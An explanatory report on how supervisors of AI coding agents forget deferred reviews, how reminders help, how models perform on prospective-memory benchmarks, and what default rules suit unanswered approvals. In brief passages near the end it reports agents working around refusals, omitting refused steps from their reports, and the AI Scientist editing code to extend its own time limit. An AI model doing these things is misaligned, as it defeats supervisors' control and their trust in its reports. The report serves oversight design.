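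When the aid flashed just as a special aircraft needed accepting, participants forgot the special action less often, and keeping the intention in mind interfered less with their other work. Aids that showed the same aircraft and actions but didn't signal this moment were no better than no aid. Loft and colleagues had expected this, because a note that is always on the screen doesn't signal when to act. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error*, however, describes such notes as somewhat helpful, but adds that participants in air traffic studies still forgot about 20% of key tasks when they had them.

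Two follow-up experiments in a similar simulation tested flashing aids. The aids reduced errors by 11% in the first experiment, where 20 special aircraft appeared over 40 minutes, and by 34% in the second, where a single special aircraft appeared 39 to 42 minutes after the instruction. The second experiment is closer to the developer's situation, since she puts off one migration and may not think of it for most of an hour. The experiments differed in both the number of aircraft and the delay, so either or both could explain why the aids helped more in the second.

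The follow-up also compared aids next to the special aircraft with aids elsewhere on the display. Participants accepted the special aircraft faster when the aid was next to it, but they dealt with other aircraft and conflicts faster when the aid was elsewhere, perhaps because they no longer scanned every aircraft for a signal. For the developer, this suggests putting the signal in the window where she is working, with a link to A's request.

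Practice and instructions matter too. In *Reducing prospective memory error and costs in simulated air traffic control* (2016), practice without aids reduced neither the errors nor the harm to other tasks. With aids, the harm disappeared as participants gained practice, though some errors remained. In a second experiment, participants had aids and less practice, but their instructions did not present the deferred action as a memory task. They performed it accurately, and their other work did not suffer. The researchers think people reserve more attention for an intention when they expect it to be harder to remember.

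A supervisor might therefore work better if she knows that the system will signal every pending review, so she doesn't have to keep them in mind. The system must actually do this, because students in Dupre and Ball's experiment who trusted their reminders did badly when the reminders didn't appear. Whether an agent will send its reminders is a separate problem.

A signal also has to last until the supervisor can respond. In another air traffic simulation, Vortac, Edwards and Manning (1995), in *Functions of External Cues in Prospective Memory*, varied when a cue was visible. The cue helped if participants could see it when it was time to act, whether or not they had seen it earlier. If a notification fades after five seconds while the supervisor is halfway through agent B's code, it is gone before she can act on it.

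A supervisor who has just remembered A may still have to finish a sentence or a test before answering it. Interruptions during such short delays can cause forgetting, and McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004) found that a simple external memory aid overcame this effect. The reminder should therefore stay on the screen until the supervisor has answered A or chosen a new time.

### What the reminder should contain

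Someone who gets a reminder at the right time may still not know what it is about. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective Memory*, tested this in four experiments. Participants had to respond to certain words, such as "school", when they came across them later. Some participants got several reminders in the meantime and others got none. According to Dewitt (2012), some reminders prompted people to think of the words, some of the action, and some of both.

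Reminders of both the words and the action were the most effective. According to the summary of the result in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type* (Peper, Alakbarova and Ball, 2022), a brief reminder of the words alone or the action alone, about a minute before the test, did not help. Thinking of "school" does not strengthen its link with the action, and a person needs that link when the word appears.

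Peper and colleagues ran four experiments. Participants judged whether words had two or three syllables, and had to respond differently to certain target words. Participants given reminders saw them at the top of the screen throughout the task.

| Experiment | What participants had to remember | What the reminder showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or four words, same action for all | The words | Helped more with four |
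| 2 | One or four categories, such as fruit, same action for all | The categories | Helped more with four |
| 3 | Words paired with closely or loosely related words to type | Both words of each pair | Helped more with loosely related pairs |
| 4 | Words paired with other words to type | The target, the word to type, or both | Only both together helped |

In the first two experiments, the target alone was enough because the action never changed. In the fourth, each target called for a different response, and the target alone did not help. The reminder apparently has to include whatever the person cannot easily supply herself. A supervisor who only approves or refuses database migrations might need only the agent's name. If one agent needs an approval, another a check and a third a follow-up, she also needs to know which action each agent needs.

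Reminders did not slow participants' syllable judgements in any of these experiments. They also became useful with fairly few targets. Peper and colleagues had earlier compared four targets with eight, and five with ten, and found that reminders helped about as much with the smaller number as with the larger. They concluded that four targets were already a heavy load, though only after the results had disappointed them. The later experiments with one and four targets support that conclusion. A supervisor with three or four different reviews pending may already have enough to remember for reminders to help.

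These results seem to conflict with those of Loft and colleagues, whose constant aids had no effect. One likely reason is that a word in the middle of an otherwise quiet screen leaves people time to glance at the top, whereas moving aircraft compete for their attention all the time. A developer with three agents and a bug tracker open is probably more like the air traffic participants, so she would need both the right content and a signal at the right time.

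### Rewriting "Agent A is waiting"

Suppose the developer has finished with B at 15:30 and a notification appears: "Agent A is waiting." It names the agent but not the decision, so it resembles the target-only reminders that failed in Peper and colleagues' fourth experiment. She may remember the migration at once, or she may have to open A's window and reread the request to find out what she has to decide. If she is busy, she can easily put off rereading it too.

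A more useful message might read:

> Agent A has stopped until you decide whether it may run the migration on the orders table. You opened this request at 14:20 but did not decide. You left a note to check the backup. Since then, a new backup has finished (15:05) and agent B has changed two files that read the same table. Your decision is due by 16:30 for the release.

The decision comes first because many notifications show only their opening words. The second sentence makes clear that she hasn't answered yet, in case she thinks she has. Her note reminds her of the specific doubt that made the request worth a careful look.

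The changes since 14:20 could alter the supervisor's decision. If B's new code expects the old table, a migration that was safe at 14:20 might break that code at 15:30. No experiment has tested whether including such changes in a reminder helps, but nearly all the developers in Long and colleagues' study had trouble reconstructing their agents' decisions. A supervisor who returns to a request after an hour has to reconstruct the decisions of every agent whose work affects it.

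The deadline in a reminder should be real, with a reason the supervisor can check. If every message gives a deadline but nothing depends on most of them, she will learn to ignore them. She also needs to know what happens when the deadline passes, which depends on the system's default rule.

If a reminder has to appear before she can act, it should also say when to act, for example "after you have submitted your comments on B's code". It then names both the task and the moment to do it, as the successful reminders of Guynn and colleagues did. The message should link to the full request instead of offering an "approve" button, since a convincing summary makes it tempting to approve the migration unread.

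### When reminders come too often

If a system reminds the developer about each of three pending reviews every ten minutes, she gets 18 reminders an hour. Suppose only three arrive when she can usefully act. She can't tell which three without looking, and if each look takes a minute, the other 15 take up a quarter of the hour. She may reasonably start ignoring reminders, but she will then ignore the useful ones too. The Association for Psychological Science reports a similar warning from Loft that reminders can backfire if they come too often or at bad moments.

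Peper and colleagues cite the 2011 air traffic experiments as evidence that people get used to a reminder that is always available. Intermittent alerts can go unopened too, as many did in the Houston clinics, but the studies there did not test whether unnecessary alerts were the reason.

Software development offers better evidence on unnecessary reminders. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft tool that reminds people about overdue pull requests. The basic version sent reminders based only on how long a pull request had been open. Recipients could mark each reminder as resolved or "won't fix", and they rejected 53% of the 3,891 they judged.

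Of 119 reminders that recipients of an early version had rejected, 86 concerned pull requests that someone had recently worked on. One developer had dealt with the reviewer's comments only the day before. Other recipients complained that they were waiting for someone else. The full version therefore waited until a pull request had been inactive for at least 24 hours, and addressed the reminder to whoever was causing the delay. Recipients rejected only 22% of the 4,081 reminders they judged from this version.

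People did not learn to ignore even the basic version, as they gave a verdict on 95% of its reminders (93% for the full version). But Nudge sends at most one reminder per pull request. In 2021 it sent 210,000 reminders about pull requests by 40,000 developers, or roughly five per author that year. The three agents in the earlier example raise 120 reviews in an eight-hour day. If a tenth of these needed a reminder, the supervisor would get 12 a day, and the Nudge data don't show how she would respond after a month of that.

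Reminding the supervisor once about each review would be a cautious start. In the Nudge trial, 18% of the pull requests that received a reminder stayed open for more than a week afterwards, so one reminder will not always be enough. A second reminder seems more likely to work if it adds new information, such as that a colleague now depends on the review. This is an inference, because Nudge never sent a second reminder.

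### Interrupting one review to save another

A reminder about A may interrupt the developer while she is reading B's code. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, answering a telephone during a simulation significantly reduced controllers' awareness of the situation. Wilson and colleagues found that an interruption did not make participants forget a deferred handoff. These results are compatible because an interruption can disrupt a person's current task even when she still remembers what she intended to do later.

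Whether switching to another agent's request is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay would do. Suppose the developer needs another 8 minutes to review B's code, and A's request would take 2. If she answers A at once, A can restart after 2 minutes instead of 10, which saves 8 minutes of the agent's time. She then needs perhaps 2 minutes to find her place in B's code, and she may forget to return to it. If there is a 5% chance that she forgets it for two hours, the expected delay to B's review is another 6 minutes, and the two delays together cancel the 8 minutes saved.

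In this example, it would be better to show the reminder right after she submits her comments on B. Waiting until then delays A by 8 minutes, which matters little because A has been idle since 14:20. Most of the harm comes from the hours when nobody remembers A, and a reminder at the next break still prevents that harm. A written reminder during a break also helped the students in Finstad and colleagues' first experiment.

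But the system should interrupt her if A's deadline falls within those 8 minutes, or if an agent is about to do something irreversible. It can do so without losing her trust only if it rarely interrupts her for anything else.

### Microsoft's trial of reminders

The Nudge trial is the closest field test of these ideas because a pull request waiting for a reviewer is much like an agent's finished work waiting for a supervisor.

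Maddila and colleagues trained a model on past pull requests to decide when one was overdue. It predicted how long each would take from features such as the day of the week, the number of reviewers and how quickly the author's earlier pull requests had closed. The predictions were off by 32.6 hours on average, compared with 36.4 hours for a rule that predicted the average time for every pull request. The researchers still preferred the model because a fixed limit would be too short for complex changes and would need adjusting for each team. But for one supervisor's queue, a fixed limit for each type of review may do nearly as well.

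To find out whom to remind, they examined 200 pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks. Reviewers were holding up 70, mostly because they hadn't started reviewing. The other 130 were waiting for their authors, who had comments to address or had not merged approved code. Always reminding the reviewer would have been wrong about two thirds of the time. Similarly, the developer should get no reminder about B's refactoring while B is still correcting faults she found.

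In 147 repositories (stores of code for particular projects), the researchers randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests to one of three conditions.

| Condition | Pull requests | Average time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours |
| Reminder based on age alone | 4,117 | 112.6 hours |
| Reminder based on age, inactivity and who was causing the delay | 4,383 | 77.7 hours |

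The basic reminders shortened the average by 43% and the full version by 61%. The paper's summary gives the 61% figure for all 8,500 pull requests that received a reminder, but the average for both versions together is about 95 hours, a reduction of 52%. The full version introduced better timing and choosing the right person at once, so the trial does not show how much each contributed to the further reduction.

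The times are also oddly short, since the supposedly overdue pull requests in the last row took only 78 hours, while those used to assess the predictions took 108 on average. The overdue ones may have been mostly small changes with short predictions, and the assessment left out any pull request that closed within a day. Maddila and colleagues do not discuss the difference, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

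A more serious problem is that the researchers randomised pull requests, not people. A developer could get a reminder about one pull request but not another. If she finished the first sooner by putting off the second, the reminder made the reminded group look faster and the comparison group look slower. Maddila and colleagues accept that a reminder delays some other work, which might be another pull request. The problem is worse for a supervisor, because she has to review all her agents' work in the same limited hours. Reminders can stop her from forgetting A's request without giving her enough time to review everything.

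Microsoft then extended Nudge to about 8,000 repositories. During 2021, 84% of pull requests closed within a week of a reminder, compared with 82% in the trial. This suggests that the tool kept working at the larger scale, but there was no comparison group without reminders.

Recipients marked 73% of the full version's reminders as resolved, counting those without a verdict, and 71.5% in the wider deployment. One wrote that people often wait for changes to a pull request and then forget to come back. Others were delayed for reasons other than forgetting, such as waiting for a related change or being on holiday. The trial therefore measured how reminders affect delays of all kinds, including those in which someone remembers a review but keeps choosing other work.

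### Faster reviews and better ones

The trial counted a pull request as finished when someone merged or abandoned it. This measures delay reasonably well but doesn't distinguish careful reviews from careless ones. After one reminder, a developer agreed to push the change through, contacted the reviewers and had it moving towards completion within eight minutes, but nobody recorded how closely the reviewers read it.

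Maddila and colleagues assume that reminders don't change the quality of reviews, but acknowledge that they did not test this. They think reminders could make people rush because they feel under pressure, or help them review better because less time passes between one look at the code and the next. The second effect could help a supervisor who would otherwise have to work out again what her agent was doing.

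Rushing is probably the greater danger with agents, because the supervisor can clear most requests with one click. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already approved some agent code without fully understanding it. A team that judges its reminders by how fast the queue empties would count such approvals as successes.

A trial with AI agents could check for this by planting known faults in some of the agents' changes and comparing how many of those faults supervisors catch with and without reminders. It should assign reminders by supervisor instead of by review, so that attention shifted from one review to another does not look like a gain. It would also have to run for weeks, long enough for people to get tired of the reminders.

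## Can AI agents be relied on to issue the reminders?

AI agents can't yet be relied on to issue reminders if the model has to keep track of them unaided. In simulated tests, language models often failed to act on a deferred task when it fell due, and did worst when they first had to check for the signal to act. Ordinary scheduling code is safer for reminders at a set time, although it misses some too. The tests measured agents directly, but simulated a week of errands rather than a supervisor's working day.

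Suppose the developer tells an agent, "Remind me when the tests pass." The agent has taken over her prospective memory task. It has to remember the instruction while doing other work, find out that the tests have passed and send her the message, and it can fail at each step. The wording adds another risk, because if the tests fail or hang, no reminder is due and she hears nothing. Asking for a reminder "when the tests end, whatever the result" would cover a failure but not a hang.

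### Memory, heartbeat or timer

A language model runs only when a program sends it input. If a request for a reminder exists only in the conversation, the model can act on it only if a later message or tool result happens to arrive at about the right time and the model connects that input to the request.

With a heartbeat, the program handles the timing by calling the model at regular intervals and asking whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can use through chat apps, did this every 30 minutes by default before version 2026.8.1. The model still had to judge whether a reminder was due. It read a short checklist and either wrote an alert or returned a fixed code meaning nothing needed attention, which the program hid from the user.

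With scheduling code, the model makes no such judgement. It turns the request into an entry with a time and an instruction, and a conventional program then tracks the time. The model can get the entry wrong or never create it, but once the entry exists, the model doesn't have to keep track of it. OpenClaw's *Automation* guide recommends a scheduled job for "Remind me in 20 minutes". OpenClaw now also runs its heartbeats as scheduled jobs.

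### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) is the most direct test of models that have to remember by themselves. The benchmark adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory in people. The model goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday actions. It also decides whether any deferred task is due, choosing from a menu that includes decoys.

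The week has 81 scored tasks. Fifteen depend on events that the model sees only if it checks the right source, such as an email inbox or an appointment portal. The model also has to check the clock to know the time. Some tasks come up a day or more after the instruction, and 11 updates cancel, replace or move earlier ones. The researchers confirmed that a player who checked everything and made no mistakes could complete every task on time.

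The main score is called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of due tasks the model selected, FP (false positives) is the number of tasks it selected that were not due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due tasks it did not select. If three tasks are due and the model selects two of them and nothing else, the score is 4 / (4 + 0 + 1), or 80%. If it selects one of the three and a decoy, the score is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. For a supervisor, a false negative is a reminder that doesn't come and a false positive is an unnecessary one.

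Liu and Gabriel tested eight models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model went through the week in eight arrangements. The table gives averages across the models. The rates for hidden events follow from the results for each source.

| Arrangement | F1 | Clock tasks done on time | Hidden-event tasks done on time | Wrong selections per week |
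|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 46.4% | 3.3% | 25 |
| Model keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 45.3% | 1.7% | 17 |
| Heartbeat if the model wants one | 65.1% | 54.7% | 10.0% | 22 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 55.2% | 10.8% | 53 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 60.4% | 15.8% | 61 |
| Three specialists and a coordinator | 45.2% | 60.4% | 5.0% | 34 |
| Majority vote of the specialists | 37.2% | 67.7% | 16.7% | 82 |
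| Unanimous vote of the specialists | 35.3% | 49.5% | 3.3% | 35 |

Liu and Gabriel's result tables show that the eight models averaged 65.1% with the optional heartbeat. In that arrangement, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, the highest of any combination, and Qwen3-32B scored 48.5%. In the abstract, Liu and Gabriel instead present 65.1% as the best score and attribute it to a GPT-5.4 agent.

The ranking of the top three arrangements is fragile because each combination of model and arrangement was scored on only one simulated week. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, rose from 42.0% alone to 71.9% with the optional heartbeat. Without that model, the to-do list would rank first, with an average of 65.0%, compared with 64.1% for the optional heartbeat and 62.6% for a model alone.

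Agents' trouble with hidden events is much clearer. The best result for a single agent, using half-hourly heartbeats, was 15.8%, or 19 successes in 120 attempts. A majority vote produced 20 successes. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked whether the library was holding an item.

More frequent prompting helped with these tasks but did harm elsewhere. Half-hourly heartbeats raised the number of wrong selections from about 25 a week to 61 and lowered F1 below that of a model with no help. The heartbeat listed sources worth checking but did not show whether anything was due, so the prompt itself may have led a model to act. Checking more often did not solve the problem either. The three specialists made 1,661 queries across the eight models, compared with 106 for the models alone, and completed only 5% of the hidden-event tasks on time.

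Liu and Gabriel don't report separate overall scores for event-based and time-based tasks, but in the single-agent arrangements, models did best when the event appeared in the scene, less well when they had to check the clock, and worst when the event was hidden. People also remember event-based tasks better than time-based ones, as long as the event is easy to notice. "When the tests pass" is an event, but it is hidden unless the test result comes back to the agent automatically, and nearly every model failed on tasks with hidden events.

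The benchmark is easier than real work because it calls the model at every step and shows it a menu containing the right action, which doesn't happen for a supervisor's agent. But the model also has to pick the request out from dozens of decoys and household chores, a difficulty that a supervisor's agent doesn't face.

### Keeping the commitment outside the model

The models may have scored low even though they retained the instruction. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) cites another benchmark, TriggerBench, on which models recalled stored information almost perfectly when asked but did far worse at using it unprompted. Students in the laboratory experiments had much the same problem with the slash key.

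Zhao and Wu's remedy, from September 2026, is a typed intention store, a list kept by ordinary code in which every commitment has the same fields. These are a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). At each step the system does the following:

1. It turns any new request into a record.
2. It applies cancellations and changes to existing records.
3. It sets aside records that cannot be due yet.
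4. It checks any hidden source that a remaining record depends on, and selects the actions that are due.

Code compares clock times and marks actions as done. The model interprets the language, including whether an event in the text matches a trigger.

On PM-Bench, the store raised the F1 of DeepSeek-Chat from 67.7% to 82.9%. Without the store, the model missed four of the seven tasks that carried over from an earlier day, and with it the model missed none. The F1 of Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, rose from 4.2% to 66.2%. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 57.4% to 70.1%, but its false alarms rose from 15 to 31 a week.

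General-purpose memory systems, which save notes and retrieve those that resemble the current situation, were no substitute. Zhao and Wu tried six with DeepSeek-Chat, and it did worse with each of them than with no memory system. Such a system may retrieve a note about the migration because today's conversation is about databases, even if the migration isn't due.

Zhao and Wu claim that small models with the store beat the best published result for large models, but they compare them with 65.1%, which is the average across eight models. GPT-5.4 had reached 79.1%, and only DeepSeek-Chat with the store scored higher.

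Another system, Pro-Memory, distinguishes remembering a request from recognising when to act on it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides after they are approved. A discussion of revisions reminds the agent of the request, but sharing the slides then would be premature. The agent should share them when the approval notice arrives, even though the notice may not mention the request. Pro-Memory stores each pending intention with the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model judges whether to act, wait, look for a missing fact, or close the intention because someone has fulfilled or withdrawn it.

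Across five models, Pro-Memory raised the average F1 on PM-Bench from 47.9% to 73.2%. It also reduced unnecessary actions, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, false alarms fell from 46 to 6 over the week. Another system, in which a second agent watches the first and passes it reminders, averaged 69.5% but did slightly better than Pro-Memory with one model, GLM-4.7.

Part of that lead came from feedback that a supervisor's agent wouldn't have. After each simulated day, the two Claude models running Pro-Memory received feedback from the benchmark's scorer, but the rival systems did not. In repeated runs with three models, Pro-Memory led the strongest rival by 3.9 points with this feedback and by 1.9 without it.

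When Bei and colleagues made Pro-Memory discard its stored intentions at every new event, F1 fell by only about two points with each Claude model. When they replaced the messages linked to each intention with the most recent ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 fell by 8.5 points and its false alarms more than doubled. The acting model could still read the earlier conversation, so a discarded intention was not necessarily lost. Even so, the results suggest that judging when to act on a request was harder than remembering it.

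Scores from the three papers are hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.2% without a memory system in Bei and colleagues' test, while the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.4% alone in Liu and Gabriel's. Bei and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning, which may partly explain the lower score. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help, higher than every model with Pro-Memory. Neither remedy has published results with GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, so a strong model could gain much less from them.

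Liu and Gabriel tested no Claude or Gemini models, and no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.4. The two later papers cover several more models but none of the newest. Bei and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments but did not test them. Newer models may do considerably better, but these scores give little indication of how much.

### Agent C at 15:00

At 14:20 the developer asks an assistant agent, separate from the other three, to remind her at 15:00 to look at C's test. What happens at 15:00 depends on how the reminder is set up.

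If no program calls the model at 15:00 and it finishes its last job at 14:45, it stays idle until she writes to it at 16:10. It might mention C then, 70 minutes late. If it is still working at 15:00, it has to check the clock without being prompted, and the models that worked alone in PM-Bench completed fewer than half of their clock tasks on time.

With half-hourly heartbeats, say at 14:55 and 15:25, the model can remind her only five minutes early or 25 minutes late. OpenClaw skipped a heartbeat when other work was running and tried again later, so a busy agent may miss the 14:55 one. By default, OpenClaw also sent no message to an outside chat app, so even if the model correctly decided to remind the developer, she would never see the reminder while busy in the bug tracker.

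Zhao and Wu's store would hold a record with 15:00 as the trigger, so the model couldn't lose track of it. But the store has no timer and acts only when something calls the agent. With the same heartbeats, the reminder would still come at 15:25, and only if the code accepted a trigger time that had already passed. Their code instead checks whether the clock exactly matches the trigger time, which works in a simulation where every due time falls on a step.

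Pro-Memory would also need a wake-up call. Its advantage is that if the developer cancels C's test at 14:40, the model should withdraw the now pointless reminder.

Scheduling code comes closest to delivering a reminder at exactly 15:00, but it can still be early or late. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a one-time reminder set for the hour or half hour can fire up to 90 seconds early, because the program spreads out requests that would otherwise arrive together. One set for 15:03 would fire on the minute. A reminder also waits if the agent is busy, so the developer should not set the reminder to check on C in C's own session. If C got stuck in the middle of its test, the reminder would be stuck too.

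Claude Code's session reminders also stop if she closes the program. If she resumes the session after 15:00, Claude Code does not restore a one-time reminder whose time has passed. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, Hermes Agent checks for due jobs every minute. If a one-time job is more than two minutes late, Hermes Agent retires it and leaves a diagnostic message. If her laptop sleeps from 14:58 to 15:05, she gets that message instead of the reminder.

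This is a poor rule for reviews, since a reminder at 15:05 would be nearly as useful as one at 15:00. A recurring check on C every half hour, which she cancels when the test is done, would be harder to lose than a single reminder. Hermes Agent by default runs a missed recurring job once when it can, and Claude Code continues with the next run after she resumes. In Claude Code, each check could run up to 15 minutes late.

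She could also have the scheduler monitor C's test directly. OpenClaw can start a job when a particular command exits, so no model would have to check whether the test has finished. She would still need the 15:00 reminder in case the test hangs.

A job may run on time without its result reaching the developer. Nous Research warns against treating a successful run as proof that the user received the result, and Hermes Agent records a failed delivery separately. Since the release described in *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw's history has also distinguished between running a job, delivering its result and completing the whole request. Neither record shows whether the developer read the message.

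### When a promised reminder does not come

A supervisor who counts on a reminder may stop trying to remember the review herself, as Dupre and Ball's students seem to have done when they trusted their reminders. None of the agent studies measured what happens to a person whose agent fails to remind her, so what follows is inferred from the two kinds of result.

Suppose a supervisor has 81 reviews to remember and would remember 60% of them unaided. An agent promises to remind her of all of them and performs as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with Pro-Memory, completing 57 of the 81 tasks on time, 4 late and 20 not at all. Suppose also that she acts on every reminder she gets and that trusting the agent halves her own chance of remembering to 30%. She then forgets 14 reviews instead of 32, all of them among the 20 for which no reminder came. She would have forgotten 8 of those 20 if the agent had promised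 nothing.

A promised reminder that never arrives is therefore worse than no promise at all. The total number of forgotten reviews still falls from 32 to 14, and on these assumptions the agent does more good than harm if it delivers at least 43% of its reminders. The average is misleading if the missing reminders are for the most important reviews. In PM-Bench, models failed most often on hidden events and did poorly on tasks that someone had changed. A supervisor is also unlikely to notice such events and changes without help.

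An agent can write "I'll remind you at 15:00" without creating an entry in any scheduler, and the developer can't tell from the message whether it did. OpenClaw once had an optional feature that tried to pick up such promises. According to OpenClaw, if the agent said it would follow up after something changed, the program might track that as an open commitment. Version 2026.8.1 removed the feature and deleted the stored commitments, including any follow-ups still pending. The guide now directs users to create explicit jobs.

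A supervisor can guard against a reminder that was promised but never scheduled by asking the agent to show the scheduled entry. Claude Code confirms when a reminder will fire and can list pending reminders. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) proposes a fuller record of each commitment an agent makes, with its status, the conditions under which it remains valid and a time to review it. A person could inspect and correct this record. Shen argues for this design but reports no test of it.

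Because OpenClaw hid replies meaning that nothing needed attention, an afternoon without messages could mean either that the heartbeats had found nothing or that they had stopped. The developer could ask for a message at 15:00 whatever the state of C's test, so that no message would mean a failure. But she would then have to notice at 15:05 that nothing had come, which is another time-based task with no cue. It would be safer to also put the check on C in her own review queue, where it would show as overdue whether or not the agent had sent anything.

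## What happens to an agent's work when its review is forgotten?

The outcome depends on the system's default rule for unanswered review requests. The system can make the agent wait, refuse the request, approve it, or let the agent continue and leave the review for later. Waiting or refusing delays the work, which usually leads someone to notice the forgotten review eventually. Approving the request or letting the agent continue avoids this delay but lets faulty work through, often without anyone noticing. Nobody appears to have compared how the four rules work with real supervisors, so the evidence consists of product documentation, design proposals and one developer's tests of existing tools.

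### One day under four rules

Suppose the developer puts off 40 reviews in a day and has a 5% chance of permanently forgetting each one. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often people forget to review AI agents' work. On average, she would forget two reviews a day, and she would have a 13% chance of forgetting none.

Today's two requests came from A, which asked at 14:20 to run the migration, and B, which asked a minute later to merge its refactoring into the shared code. Suppose the migration would delete a column that the company's invoicing program still reads, while the refactoring has no faults. The table shows what happens under each rule if the system applies it to both requests, with a one-hour deadline where the rule needs one.

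| Default rule | A's faulty migration | B's sound refactoring | Who bears the cost | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | Never runs; A sits idle | Stays unmerged | People who need either piece of work | A colleague who asks where the work is |
| Refuse after a deadline | Refused at 15:20 | Refused at 15:21 | The same people, and the developer who has to restart the work | Anyone who reads the agents' final reports |
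| Approve after a deadline | Runs at 15:20 | Merged at 15:21 | People who send or receive invoices | Nobody until the invoices fail |
| Carry on, review afterwards | Runs at 14:20 | Merged at 14:21 | People who send or receive invoices | Nobody until the invoices fail, unless someone checks a list of reviews still owed |

Waiting and refusing block the faulty migration but also hold up sound code. The other two rules do the opposite. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the work is to be faulty (p), how much harm it does if it goes ahead unread (H), and how much it costs to hold up sound work (D). Blocking is the better rule when

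p × H > (1 − p) × D

If one request in ten is faulty, blocking is worthwhile only when a fault would do more than nine times as much harm as the delay. Broken invoices could easily be that much worse than a late migration, but a small fault in a refactoring might not be.

### Waiting without a limit

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists three ways a harness can handle an unanswered request. It can refuse the request after a set time, which prevents a stall but makes the decision for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to her but may stall the agent. Or it can wait indefinitely and remind her once, so she at least hears about the stall.

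In the study, four of the five harnesses whose rule was known wait indefinitely. This count comes from notes on manual tests that did not record versions or dates, so it is only a rough guide to current practice. The study also favours leaving the answer to the person, and holds that a running harness should never answer an approval request automatically.

This rule is cautious because an agent that does nothing rarely breaks anything, and A can still run the migration if the developer remembers it at 17:00. The delay affects the people waiting for the work. They may notice it before she does, since the status on her own screen can be wrong. The study lists several such display faults, including a harness that shows "Nothing running" while a chat is waiting for approval.

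An agent can do other work while it waits for a review. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system in which the agent learns that an approval is pending, turns to other tasks, and resumes the suspended one when the answer comes. This saves the agent's time, but it also makes a forgotten review harder to notice, because a supervisor who sees agent A busy all afternoon has less reason to wonder about the migration.

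Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, warns that agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are away and approvals have no time limit or substitute reviewer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists such approvals as a common mistake. Developers who use AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, can set their own time limit in seconds.

On AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service for running agents, badly written code for waiting on a review can stop the agent from answering the service's regular health checks. The service then ends the session after 15 minutes. If the agent was meant to wait all afternoon, its session could end long before the developer remembers it.

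### Refusing after a deadline

When a review deadline passes, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or defaulting to a safe action, usually blocking the operation. In the Houston clinics, alerts sent to two doctors at once were handled worse than alerts sent to one, possibly because each doctor relied on the other. Handing over the request after a deadline may avoid that problem, as long as the system notifies the second reviewer that she is now responsible for it.

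Refusing both requests stops A's faulty migration but also rejects B's sound code. The developer then has to find out that B's request was refused and start it again. She may not find out quickly, because an agent can work around a refusal or leave the refused step out of its final report.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a message containing only "denied" can prompt an agent to retry or look for another route. The message should state who or what refused and that the action did not take place. For A, it might read, "Nobody answered within an hour, so the migration has not run." The study does not establish how often models try to get around a refusal.

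*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a related case. When the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, ran into a time limit on its experiments, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments. A refusal therefore needs to hold even if the agent tries a different command.

The harness study recommends refusing requests for approval immediately when nobody is there to answer them, for example during a scheduled job at night. The agent can then finish whatever it is allowed to do, and the developer finds the refusals in the morning. But someone has to write rules in advance for every action the job may take.

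Refusing a request is safe only if it is safe to leave things as they are. If an agent asks to renew a security certificate that expires at 16:00, a refusal at 15:20 could take a website offline. The system should pass such a request to someone else well before the deadline.

### Approving after a deadline

Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan before it writes any code. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a user who navigates away doesn't need to keep watching Jules, because the plan is eventually approved automatically when a timer runs out.

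The risk is limited because the timer approves only a plan, and Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's. A bad plan may waste an hour of the agent's work, but it should not break anything customers use. Applying the same rule to A's migration, however, would break the invoicing program.

Google has since added a second agent that criticises and revises any plan that no person reviews. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. The company's own figure suggests that an automatic check is better than none, but it does not show how the second agent compares with a human reviewer.

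*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a way to build legal and company rules into the software that runs agents. It rejects the option of approving an action that needs a person's decision just because no one has responded. Requests are most likely to go unanswered when reviewers are overloaded, so approving them by default would remove human review most often at those times.

Approval by default is also the hardest of the four rules to notice, because the work arrives on time, nobody complains, and the log may contain an approval that looks like any other.

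### Reviewing afterwards

Under the last rule, the agent acts at once and the supervisor checks the result later. Passi and Singh call this post-hoc auditing, in which a person reconstructs what an agent did. They also argue that oversight works only if people can intervene in time. Once the agent has acted, this depends on how long they can still undo its work.

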